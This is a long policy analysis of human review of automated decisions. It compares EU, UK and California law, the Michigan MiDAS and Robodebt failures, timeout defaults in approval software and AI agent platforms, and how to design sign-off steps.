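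A business whose technology does fall under the rules must notify people before using it for a significant decision, explain on request how it was used, and let them opt out. According to CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized*, it can refuse the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a qualified human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Further exceptions cover hiring, admissions, pay and the allocation of work. The right to opt out is unusual because it lets people avoid an automated decision beforehand, whereas the UK would only let them challenge it afterwards. But most businesses that can offer an appeal instead will probably prefer to, because everyone who opts out needs a human decision, while many people who receive an automated decision will never appeal.

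Lending is among the significant decisions the rules cover. In practice, most lenders would be exempt from them for loan applications, because California's privacy statute excludes personal information already covered by federal financial privacy law. The comparisons below ignore that exemption to show how the test works.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

A lender cannot avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Some systems on the high-risk list can be exempt if they only do preparatory work or otherwise don't materially influence a decision, but systems that profile people cannot. The lender's model profiles people, so it is high-risk under both rule A and rule B.

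Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to use the system in a particular situation. They must also be able to override or reverse its output and stop the system safely. The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender that builds and uses its own high-risk model has both sets of duties.

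Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers can do. It does not require anyone to approve each decision or even look at it, so rule B could comply if reviewers understand the model and can stop any letter. A regulator might still object that five reviewers who can open only 240 of 600 files don't have the support to oversee the system effectively. That would be a reasonable reading of "effectively", but the article sets no number. Reviewers may also be aware of automation bias and still not resist it, as may have happened with the radiologists who followed an AI system's wrong suggestions.

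The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which typically means matching faces from a camera against a database without people's active involvement. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match unless "at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Both people must therefore approve affirmatively, and silence from either blocks the action. The rule does not apply to a lender that checks an applicant's selfie against their passport, because that only confirms that the applicant is who they claim to be. EU or national law can also waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Those are some of the most likely uses of the technology, so the exemption could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

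How much a second person adds depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. The lender's hurried reviewers each catch 30% of wrong refusals. If a second reviewer read every file independently for another three minutes, the pair would catch 51%. If both missed the same errors because they trusted the score, the pair would still catch 30%, in twice the reviewing time. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) should help, since the second person can't just countersign the first person's conclusion, but both start from the same computer-generated match.

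The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until December 2027, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule on the lender's reviewers.

Once the requirements apply, they should also help people get explanations. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a significant decision that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so an applicant whose refusal was properly reviewed could use this right even where the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's reading of the GDPR would give them no right to an explanation.

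### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive leaves companies the least choice. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's contract or account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". A platform can't avoid this requirement by getting consent, showing that automation is necessary or offering a review afterwards. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

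The article does not define what it means for a human to take a decision, so the argument about Uber's team in Kraków could come up again under the new rule. Other parts of the directive make it harder for platforms to rely on a token reviewer. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing this work. None of the other rules in this section gives reviewers comparable protection, although fear of the consequences is one reason operators fail to override a system.

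Workers must receive written reasons for a restriction, suspension or termination by the day it takes effect. If they ask for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. A reviewer who has to give reasons specific to the worker's case will find it harder to approve a file without reading it, unless the software also writes the reasons.

Such a strict rule can cause harm when waiting is dangerous. If customers report that a driver has threatened them, the platform needs someone available to suspend the account, even at three in the morning. A large company can staff a night shift, but a small one may struggle. A tired employee who approves every suspension on that shift would still formally comply.

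### What each law rewards

An organisation can respond to these laws by employing reviewers who actually decide, by employing token reviewers, or by admitting that software decides and providing safeguards. The lender's figures allow a rough comparison of the three. Suppose real reviewers spend 7.5 minutes on every refusal and catch half the errors, while token reviewers sign each file in ten seconds and catch none. If the lender admits automation, suppose that, as before, 10% of rightly refused applicants and 20% of wrongly refused ones ask for a review, and that reviewers spend 15 minutes on each request and correct every mistake.

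| Response | Reviewers needed | Wrong refusals a day that stand |
|---|---|---|
| Real review of every refusal | 13 | 9 |
| Admitted automation, with review on request | 3 | 14.4 |
| Token signatures | Less than one | 18 |

Token review is always the cheapest option unless a regulator catches it. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the lender may be unable to justify automation. It would then need 13 reviewers to comply with the law, and may be tempted to employ one and call the decisions human. The UK has made the option in the table's middle row lawful in most cases, so a lender there saves fewer than three reviewers by using token review, instead of about 12, and takes a legal risk by doing so.

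California law gives businesses a similar choice. The National Law Review points out that a business with sufficient human involvement avoids the compliance work altogether. This benefits businesses that use real reviewers and, equally, those that can pass off token reviewers as real. A business that admits its decisions are automated can limit its compliance costs by offering an appeal instead of an opt-out.

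The lender can't escape the AI Act's requirements by adding a token reviewer, because the model is high-risk with or without one. The greater danger is that the lender will buy software with an override button, train its staff about automation bias, and never find out whether anyone uses the button. The Platform Work Directive rules out the middle row for suspensions and dismissals, so it pushes platforms towards human review and relies on enforcement to make that review meaningful.

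### For and against the UK's approach

The best argument for the UK's approach is that it makes it easier for organisations to admit that a decision was automated. An applicant who knows that software refused them can ask for a human review, supply the missing payslip and contest the result, whereas one who gets a token review has those rights only if they can prove that the review was a sham. Automation can also be faster and more consistent than hurried people, and the lender's three-minute reviews are weak evidence for keeping a person in every decision. The ICO cites a government estimate that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, but the estimate comes from the department that runs them and doesn't account for the harm to people wrongly suspected.

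The case against is that a right of challenge shifts the work of finding errors to the people harmed by them. In the table, admitted automation leaves 14.4 wrong refusals standing, compared with 9 under real review. It also reduces organisations' duties to people who never complain. In a government survey, 91% of adults said they had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. There is also some uncertainty because a future minister could weaken the test of meaningful involvement by regulation, without a new Act.

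On these invented figures, the argument depends on what lenders would do under a stricter law. A lender that replaces token signatures with openly automated decisions prevents 3.6 wrong refusals a day, while one that replaces ten real reviewers lets through 5.4 more. If every lender switched, the UK's approach would reduce errors only if more than 60% of them would otherwise have used token reviewers.

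The recruitment study suggests that token review is common, which favours the UK's approach. But the employers in the study believed that people were already making the decisions, so they had no reason to start treating those decisions as automated. The ICO gathered its evidence before the new articles took effect, so the evidence can't show whether the relaxed rules have made employers more candid. If organisations with token review mostly carry on as before while careful ones cut their reviewers, the UK will have the drawbacks of its approach without the benefits. The ICO could prevent that by asking organisations that claim human involvement for their records of individual decisions, starting with the rejections.

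### Rules A and B under each test

The table applies the tests to a single refusal. The last two rows are analogies, since one rule covers biometric matches and the other covers platform workers. All entries for rule B are inferences, because none of the texts mentions a veto window. The reviewer in the second column is competent and has the authority to change the decision.

| Test | Rule A: reviewer assesses the file and signs | Rule A: reviewer signs without assessing it | Rule B: nobody opens the file | Rule B: reviewer assesses the file and lets it go |
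|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Article 22A, as the ICO's draft reads it | Human decision | Solely automated | Solely automated | Probably a human decision, if the lender kept a record |
| UK test for the intelligence services | Not entirely automated | Not entirely automated | Probably not entirely automated | Not entirely automated |
| California | Human involvement, if the reviewer also analysed other relevant information | No human involvement | No human involvement | Probably human involvement, on the same condition |
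| AI Act, Article 14 | Depends on design and staffing | Depends on design and staffing | Depends on design and staffing | Depends on design and staffing |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Not enough without a second person | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Platform Work Directive | Complies | Probably breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Doubtful |

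## Choosing what happens when nobody answers

The legal tests limit what an organisation may do with an unanswered proposal, but they usually let the designer choose whether the system releases, refuses, holds or escalates it. If the designer doesn't choose, the software's default applies, which on at least one platform for AI agents is to go ahead after five minutes without an answer.

### Sorting the decisions

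One timeout rule rarely suits everything an organisation automates. Besides refusing loans, the lender's software might propose waiving a late fee, closing an account or blocking a suspicious payment. The right rule for each depends on what the decision does to the person, whether anyone can undo it, and what happens while it is pending.

The effect on the person matters most. If a lender sends a fee waiver that nobody has reviewed, it loses a few euros and the customer is better off, but with an unreviewed refusal, the customer bears the consequences of the lender's failure to check.

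People easily overestimate how reversible a decision is. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a guide to configuring AI agents on an industrial data platform, suggests asking how long it would take to restore the previous state, and whether anything outside the platform will act on the result before then. The second question matters when a lender sends a refusal letter. The lender can offer the loan a week later, but by then the seller may have found another buyer.

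Urgency should mean that someone will come to harm while the decision waits. A long queue means that the lender has too few reviewers or too many proposals, but it is not urgent in this sense, because any single refusal could wait until tomorrow.

| Type of decision | Example | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the person, and the organisation can absorb a mistake | Waiving a late fee | Release |
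| Harms the person, but can wait | Refusing a loan | Hold, then escalate |
| Harms the person, and nobody can fully undo it | Closing an account and deleting its records | Hold until someone decides |
| Prevents harm that would occur within minutes or hours | Blocking a suspicious payment | Release the mildest measure that works, and escalate |
| Goes out of date | Installing a software update | Refuse, and require a new proposal |

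Escalation only passes the question to somebody else, so the designer also has to decide what happens if that person doesn't answer. For a loan refusal, the last step should be to hold the file and warn a manager who can assign more reviewers.

Refusing a proposal by default is safe only if doing nothing is safe. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks permission to stop a production line after a measurement fails its quality checks. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the agent cancels the stop and the line keeps running. That may be sensible where a false alarm costs more than a batch of faulty goods, but it would be dangerous if the fault could injure someone.

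### What holding and releasing cost

For a decision that can wait, the designer can compare the cost of holding it with the cost of releasing it unread. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the applicant €2,000, and a day's delay to a correct one costs €30 because the applicant can't yet try another lender. A share *p* of the refusals is wrong, and a reviewer who opens the file a day late catches every error. The average costs per refusal are then:

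- releasing it unread: €2,000 × *p*
- holding it for a day: €30 × (1 − *p*)

The two costs are equal when *p* is 30 / 2,030, so holding is cheaper when more than about 1.5% of proposals are wrong. At the lender, 3% are wrong. For the 360 refusals that nobody opens under rule B, releasing them costs €21,600 and holding them for a day costs about €10,500.

Holding becomes less attractive if reviewers take longer or miss errors. If they answer after *t* days and catch a share *d* of the wrong refusals, holding is worthwhile only when the share of proposals that are wrong exceeds 30*t* / (30*t* + 2,000*d*). The table shows this break-even share.

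| Delay | Reviewers catch every error | They catch half | They catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 2 days | 2.9% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| 5 days | 7.0% | 13.0% | 20.0% |

When 3% of refusals are wrong, a one-day hold for review helps applicants only slightly more than the wait harms them if reviewers catch half the errors, as they do at 7.5 minutes per file. At 3 minutes per file, reviewers catch 30% of the errors, and the wait does more harm than the review prevents.

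The lender can't keep the delay to one day either. Its five reviewers read 240 files a day at the careful pace, while 600 arrive, so the backlog grows by 360 files a day. After two days, 720 files are waiting, which is three days' work. A hold rule gives the lender time to deal with an absence or a busy week, but it can't make up for a permanent shortage of reviewers.

The lender could do better if its software could identify doubtful refusals. Suppose it can separate 100 refusals, of which 15% are wrong, from 500, of which 0.6% are wrong. The total is still 18 errors. If the lender holds only the 100, its reviewers can read them all the same day and catch half of the 15 errors. Then 10.5 wrong refusals go out instead of the 14.4 under rule B, and nobody waits long. This only works if the software's estimates are accurate, which the lender would have to check by reviewing a random sample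 of the 500.

The answer also depends on whose costs the lender counts. If it counts the €200 of profit it loses by refusing a good customer but not the €1,800 the applicant loses, and still puts the delay at €30, it will release unread refusals as long as fewer than 13% of them are wrong.

The comparison doesn't determine whether releasing unread refusals is legal. Even if doing so is cheaper, the refusals are very probably solely automated decisions, so a lender in the EU still needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

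### When silence means yes

The argument for passive approval is much stronger in public administration than in the lender's case. Suppose someone has rented premises for a driving school, but the licensing authority doesn't reply to their application. If silence blocks the licence, the applicant keeps paying rent for as long as the authority neglects the application.

The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as the Services Directive, provides for tacit authorisation. Under Article 13(4), if an authority does not respond in time to a service provider's application, the application is treated as approved. The authority may extend the deadline once if the case is complex, but it must give reasons before the original period ends. Member states can set a different rule when justified by overriding reasons of public interest, including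 the legitimate interests of third parties.

France went further in 2013 and made acceptance the general rule after two months of official silence, which had previously meant refusal. *Le juge et l'administration inerte* (2023), the French answers to a questionnaire from ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, describes this as a profound change in administrative culture. The reformers hoped that the risk of accidentally granting something unlawful would push officials to answer, so the rule puts pressure on the party that is late.

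The French rule has safeguards. When an authority acknowledges an application, it must tell the applicant what silence will mean, according to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. If the authority would have to publicise an explicit decision, it must publish the application and the date on which silence will count as acceptance, so that neighbours and competitors can react. The authority can withdraw an unlawful approval on its own initiative, but only within four months.

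The reform also has many exceptions, and when it passed, it applied to only about a third of French administrative procedures. Silence still means refusal when, for example, acceptance would endanger national security or public order, or when a residence permit application has gone unanswered for four months. Silence also means refusal for most requests for money, to protect public funds. Even if the lender were a French public body, an applicant could not expect to get a loan through silence.

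A refusal by silence can still help the applicant, who can challenge it in court instead of waiting indefinitely. According to ACA-Europe's answers from Malta, two months without a reply count as a refusal there, and no rule allows silence to grant a request.

Spain's 2015 administrative procedure law shows the logic most clearly because it covers both helpful and harmful decisions, and an authority's silence usually favours the person in both. When someone applies for something and the authority doesn't answer, the application is generally approved, with exceptions such as activities that could damage the environment. When an authority starts proceedings that could penalise someone and misses its deadline, the proceedings lapse.

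Open-source software projects use passive approval because volunteers in different time zones would get little done if every small change needed several replies. Under "lazy consensus", a contributor announces a change and goes ahead if nobody objects, often after 72 hours. Version control keeps the old code, so someone who was away can still undo a mistake. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of these projects, does not use lazy consensus for releases. It requires at least three votes in favour, because nobody can recall software that thousands of people have already downloaded.

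Some companies want to extend the idea to ordinary office approvals. *Why opt-out is a better default in Slack workflow approvals*, a marketing post by the software vendor hoop.dev, describes a team that stops work until its manager has approved a string of requests, though only rare exceptions needed attention. It recommends letting work continue unless someone clicks to stop it. The complaint is fair, and the proposal is reasonable for tasks that a team can redo. But the post also recommends short messages, which make it harder for a busy manager to recognise an exception.

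### When a person's silence is not consent

Data protection law, by contrast, does not treat silence as consent. Recital 32 of the GDPR requires a "clear affirmative act". In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice considered a German company's online lottery, whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing the company to store advertising cookies on the user's device. The Court held that a user who left the box ticked had not consented, because the user might not have read the accompanying text or even noticed the box.

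The law accepts silence as approval in the driving instructor's case but not in Planet49's, and the difference is whom the default favours. Silence is ambiguous in both cases, since an official who misses a deadline may not have read the file either. The driving instructor benefits from the authority's silence, which the authority could have prevented by doing its job. Planet49 benefited when its users left alone a box that it had ticked itself. If companies could treat that as consent, they would have an incentive to make the box hard to notice.

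The other difference is whether someone can undo a mistake. A programmer can restore old code within minutes, and a French authority has four months to withdraw an unlawful licence. A user can delete a cookie but can't take back the information that advertisers have already collected with it.

Rule B does badly on both counts. A reviewer's silence saves the lender money and harms the applicant, who had no say in whether anyone opened the file. Even if the lender later reverses the refusal, it may not be able to undo the consequences.

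The test is harder to apply when silence helps one person and harms another. A tacit building permit helps the owner but may block the neighbour's light, and nobody will want to demolish the building afterwards. The Services Directive accounts for such conflicts through its exception for third parties, and a designer can account for them by asking who else a released decision would affect.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

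Michigan counted people's silence as evidence that they had committed fraud. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in one of the resulting lawsuits, describes how the system worked.

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people had claimed. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic communication had 10 days to reply, and the others had 14. If no reply came in time, the system recorded, usually at night, that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency.

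Replying did not always help, because certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant explained that the error was unintentional. The software could not assess intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they missed that deadline too, the system sent a demand for payment. If they still didn't pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and if that was not enough, the agency took money from their wages. A person who never responded could therefore go through several stages, each of which treated the outcome of the previous missed deadline as settled.

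Many people had innocent reasons for not answering. MiDAS reviewed six years of past claims, so it sent questionnaires to people who no longer received benefits and had stopped checking their online accounts. In another ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts that the system sometimes failed to send the questionnaire, and that the agency had no other way of telling people about it.

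The questionnaire did not warn people what would happen if they ignored it, although its predecessor had. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to make clear that replying was not voluntary and to have an examiner review each decision the system proposed. The agency adopted neither recommendation. Even the proposed review would have favoured the software, since an examiner who disagreed with it would have needed a manager's approval.

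Three of the people who sued show how the process could go wrong:

- **Kristen Mendyk** had moved before the agency sent the 2013 questionnaire to her old address. She conceded that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. The agency charged her $9,355 in overpaid benefits and $22,702 in penalties, and collected almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages.
- **Patti Jo Cahoo** received an email telling her to check her account, more than ten months after her benefits had ended. She did not respond. A year later the agency demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. She admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails.
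- **Grant Bauserman** did object in time, as the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts. The agency took his tax refund anyway while his protest was pending. It later concluded that he had been entitled to all his benefits, and returned the money.

Deleting an email is not evidence that someone lied about their wages two years earlier, even if the state could argue that Cahoo and Mendyk were partly to blame because claimants had to read their messages and keep their addresses current. Bauserman's case shows a different fault, since a veto window works only if an objection stops the process while someone considers it.

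#### How often the findings were wrong

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and began reviewing the old ones. Its first results appeared in December 2016. Staff had examined 22,427 of the 53,633 automated findings and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and other news reports described this as a 93% error rate.

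A fuller count followed in August 2017. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

| How the original finding came about | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer decided | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer referred the case to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

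Altogether the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, and set out to refund $20.8 million. The 85% figure is a better guide than the earlier 93% because it covers all the computer-decided cases that were not appealed, not just the first batch.

According to the Talent Investment Agency, most of the 44,000 people whose fraud findings were reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, the unemployment agency had misunderstood their wages. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in 72% of the reversals at that stage, the agency had spread an employer's wage figure for a whole quarter evenly across the weeks. Someone who worked in January and lost their job in February would therefore appear to be earning wages in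 March while claiming benefits.

Investigators were wrong less often than the computer, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Almost half of the cases that went to an investigator were still decided wrongly. The federal court found that staff could make fraud findings using the same "logic trees" as the software, which treated a missed reply as fraud. A reviewer who has to follow that rule will reach the same wrong result as the computer.

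The figures also show that a right of appeal can achieve little. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases from the same period, only about 7% of the total. The earlier lending example assumed that 20% of wrongly refused applicants would ask for a review, which is optimistic if the notices are confusing or never arrive.

#### The lawsuits and the settlement

In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting money on these findings until staff had reviewed and affirmed each one, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The state announced a settlement of the case in February. It had already changed its law through the Michigan Legislature's *HB4982* (2016), which requires additional notice and examination before a finding of fraud and bars the agency from basing one solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

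Bauserman and others sued Michigan for damages in state court, arguing that it had taken their property without due process. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for such a violation of its constitution. Two of the three dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test, under which she found no right to damages in this case. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true, and they never went to trial because the state agreed that October to pay $20 million. The Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)).

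The agency initially estimated that MiDAS had affected more than 40,000 people, but a ruling before the settlement limited the lawsuit to those who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that this left 8,205 people eligible, of whom 3,206 filed claims. Those totals don't show how many of the other 4,999 didn't want the money and how many never heard about it.

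The agency's officials had more success in the federal courts. In the 2023 appeal ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the judges held that two supervisors were immune from the four remaining plaintiffs' claims. The plaintiffs had received notices and could have appealed at several levels before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. The judges did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices violated the constitution. Managers can therefore avoid personal liability even when tens of thousands of people are wrongly accused through a process they oversee.

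#### The same mistake in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme also assigned debts to people who did not reply. When tax records differed from the income a welfare recipient had reported, the government asked the recipient to explain. If the person did not supply payslips or other details, the system divided their annual income equally across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight they spent unemployed.

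In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. In both countries, the authority needed weekly or fortnightly earnings to prove its case, and used an average when the person who might have supplied the real figures did not reply.

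### Timeout settings in software

Software developers face the same choice whenever they build an approval step. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and publish code, offers both affirmative and passive approval in the same menu. A team can require a reviewer to approve a deployment, the step that puts new code into use. If nobody approves it within 30 days, it fails. The team can also set a wait timer, which delays the deployment for a fixed period and then lets it go ahead unless someone with permission has cancelled it.

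If nobody answers a request to approve a deployment, letting the deployment fail is a sensible default. The old version keeps running, and after a month the new code may no longer fit with changes other programmers have made.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building AI agents on its platform, includes an example in which an expense claim waits up to seven days for approval. If the time runs out, the code reports an escalation to a manager and ends with an error, so the claim goes unpaid. Another example sends a reminder after 4 hours and escalates after 24, but the escalation in the printed code only writes a line to a log. A developer who copies it would need to add a real notification for the escalation to reach anyone.

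The guide's basic example, a complete workflow for expense claims, does not check whether the wait for approval timed out. The guide's separate code for handling timeouts is written as if an expired wait returns an empty answer. If it does, the basic workflow would process an expense that nobody had approved. A designer should test this by submitting a request, letting it time out and checking whether the expense is processed.

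HiveMQ's platform lets the designer choose whether an agent continues, skips the action for now or cancels it when nobody answers its approval request. The platform sorts actions into an "autonomous" lane that needs no approval, a "supervised" lane for reversible changes, and a "controlled" lane for high-impact actions such as deleting records. These lanes roughly sort actions by effect and reversibility. The guide recommends cancelling controlled actions if nobody answers in time.

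By default, a new agent carries out every action without asking anyone. If the designer requires approval but sets no timeout rule, the agent continues after five minutes without an answer, as though a person had agreed. The guide describes controlled actions as never running without approval, but it also says that the general timeout settings apply to all lanes unless the designer overrides them. A careful designer would therefore explicitly set the timeout rule to "reject" for every controlled action.

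The blog elbruno (2026) takes the strictest approach, in a code example for Microsoft's Agent Framework. An agent asks for approval to make a simulated share purchase and gives the user five seconds to answer. It asks up to five times, then treats the request as denied. A denial blocks all further approval requests until the user gives the agent a new instruction, so the agent can't keep asking until the user gives in. The intervals are short because the code is a demonstration. A real user who stepped away for half a minute would miss the trade, but that is easier to put right than an unwanted purchase.

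| Software | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|
| GitHub, required reviewer | The deployment fails after 30 days |
| GitHub, wait timer | The deployment goes ahead when the timer ends |
| Cloudflare, timeout-handling example | The claim fails after 7 days |
| HiveMQ, built-in default | The action goes ahead after 5 minutes |
| elbruno, share purchase example | The system denies the request after five attempts |

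These settings are easy to change, so an organisation that relies on one should record who chose it and why. An administrator who changes "reject" to "continue" replaces affirmative approval with passive approval for every later case, and reviewers may see no difference on their screens.

### Emergency exceptions

An approval rule sometimes needs an exception for emergencies. If software detects that a thief is emptying a customer's account at three in the morning, the bank can't wait for a reviewer to arrive at nine. The bank can let the software block the payment, as long as the software blocks as little as possible and someone reviews the case soon. Delaying one transfer for a few hours usually does less harm than closing the account.

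Such exceptions easily become routine when a heavy workload triggers them. Suppose the lender holds refusals until someone signs them, but has the system release all pending refusals if more than 300 remain at the end of the day. Its careful reviewers leave 360 unread every day, so the exception applies daily from the start, and 60% of refusals go out without the approval that the manual still requires.

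An exception for nights and weekends can grow in the same way. HiveMQ suggests that agents running outside staffed hours could continue without approval after a short timeout, but only for actions that can tolerate it. If staff work nine to five on weekdays, 76% of the week is unstaffed, so an agent that works around the clock would spend most of its time under the exception.

By default, GitHub lets administrators bypass a required review, which is useful when a faulty update has taken a website offline. But if the person who wants to publish the code also decides what counts as an emergency, they may start to treat a deadline as one. Each bypass that causes no trouble makes the next one easier to justify, and nobody sees the errors that a review would have caught.

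A lender can resist this by defining an emergency as harm that will occur before a reviewer can act, so a full queue would not qualify. Someone other than the person requesting the exception should approve its use where time allows. The exception should expire after a set period, and a reviewer should examine every case it covered on the next working day. The lender can count how many decisions went through the exception each month. If the number stays high, the lender needs more staff or has to admit that it has automated those decisions.

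When the reviewers are absent, the lender can suspend the deadline. France did this at the start of the pandemic in 2020. According to ACA-Europe's French answers, the government extended or suspended administrative deadlines that would have expired between 12 March and 23 June, instead of letting silence decide applications as usual while offices were closed. A lender whose five reviewers are all ill could pause its pending refusals and tell the applicants, who would at least know to try another lender.

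## Designing the sign-off

Besides setting a timeout rule for when nobody answers, the design of a sign-off determines what counts as an answer and whether the reviewer can give a good one. Suppose the lender with 600 refusals a day sends each one only after someone approves it.

### The states of a case

Programmers often build an approval step as a set of states, with rules for how a case moves between them, and a loan refusal needs seven states.

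| State | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has produced a refusal, which the system saves as a numbered version | Assigned |
| Assigned | The system has sent the case to a named reviewer | Opened or expired |
| Opened | The reviewer has the file on screen | Approved, changed, rejected or expired |
| Approved | An authorised reviewer has signed this version | The letter goes out, unless the data change first |
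| Changed | The reviewer has altered the proposal, for instance to a smaller loan | Proposed, as a new version |
| Rejected | The reviewer has discarded the refusal | A loan officer decides the application afresh |
| Expired | The deadline has passed without a decision | Assigned, to a substitute |

The system may send a refusal only if it finds a recorded approval of that exact version by someone authorised to give it.

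The software should therefore send the letter only if it finds an approval, rather than whenever it finds no rejection. Both checks can give the same result when everything works, but if a record goes missing or a program crashes halfway, the first leaves the letter unsent and the second sends it.

### What makes an approval valid

An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. Suppose a reviewer signs a loan refusal at ten, the applicant uploads a missing payslip at eleven, and the letter goes out at five. The lender has then refused the loan based on an outdated file, and the signature makes it look as if someone considered the payslip. To prevent this, the system can compute a fingerprint of the case, which is a short code that changes whenever the data change. It does this when the reviewer signs and again just before the decision is released. If the codes differ, the approval is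 void. The lender has to choose which data to include in the fingerprint, or correcting a phone number would void an approval too. The fingerprint should also cover every effect of the decision, so that a reviewer who signs a refusal doesn't unknowingly lower an overdraft limit as well.

The screen should not preselect an answer, and approving should take as much effort as rejecting. If rejecting requires a written explanation and approving takes one click, approval is the default even if no answer is preselected. Both should therefore require a short reason that mentions a fact from the file. This makes it harder to sign without reading the file, although a tired reviewer can paste the same sentence into every case. Signing without reading is even easier if the reviewer can pick from a menu of standard reasons, and a reason drafted by software is another automated output for the reviewer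 to approve.

Reviewers should not be able to approve cases in bulk, because one click on 50 refusals does not show that the reviewer considered any of them. They should be able to stop cases in bulk, however. A reviewer who notices that the software has misread every payslip from one employer should be able to hold all the affected refusals at once. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes "stop-the-line" authority to pause an entire system without risk of reprisal.

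The approver must be a named person who can reject a proposal without being punished for it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm's choice, but rarely did. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* lists heavy workloads, poor training and organisational pressure among the reasons why they often could not. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation draft of guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, reports that the advisers' handbook told them the system recorded every change they made, and that a trainer warned them the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

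An organisation still needs records of who overrode which decisions. It can make these records less intimidating by documenting approvals in the same detail as rejections, so that reviewers have to account for agreeing as well as disagreeing. The AP thinks reviewers should not be punished for honest mistakes, but it does not exempt them from all consequences for bad decisions.

Each named approver needs a substitute with the same authority and training to cover illness and holidays. Without one, cases pile up, and colleagues may start using the absent approver's login, so the record would name the wrong person as the decision-maker.

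For the most serious decisions, a second person should approve without seeing the first person's answer. This is meant to catch mistakes that one competent reviewer would miss, and the AI Act already requires it for most biometric matches. The EDPS recommends it for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people, such as disciplinary proceedings, along with a documented way to break ties. Requiring it for every loan refusal would raise the number of careful reviewers the lender needs from about 13 to 25, so the lender might reserve it for closing an account and deleting the records.

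### The Dutch guidance

These conditions control what a signature can do, but they don't ensure that the person signing can judge the case. The AP published guidance on that subject in July 2025. According to its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the guidance gives questions and examples under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The examples below come from the March draft, which has the same four parts.

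The part on people covers what a human can contribute that the algorithm cannot. An algorithm might flag a warehouse employee for clocking in late, while a manager would see that the employee had a dentist appointment. It might also treat a huge amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma. A delivery company's algorithm uses customers' ratings to select complaints for investigation. A reviewer adds a different assessment by reading the same complaints to see whether they are specific and serious, because a vague one may come from a customer who wants to harass the driver.

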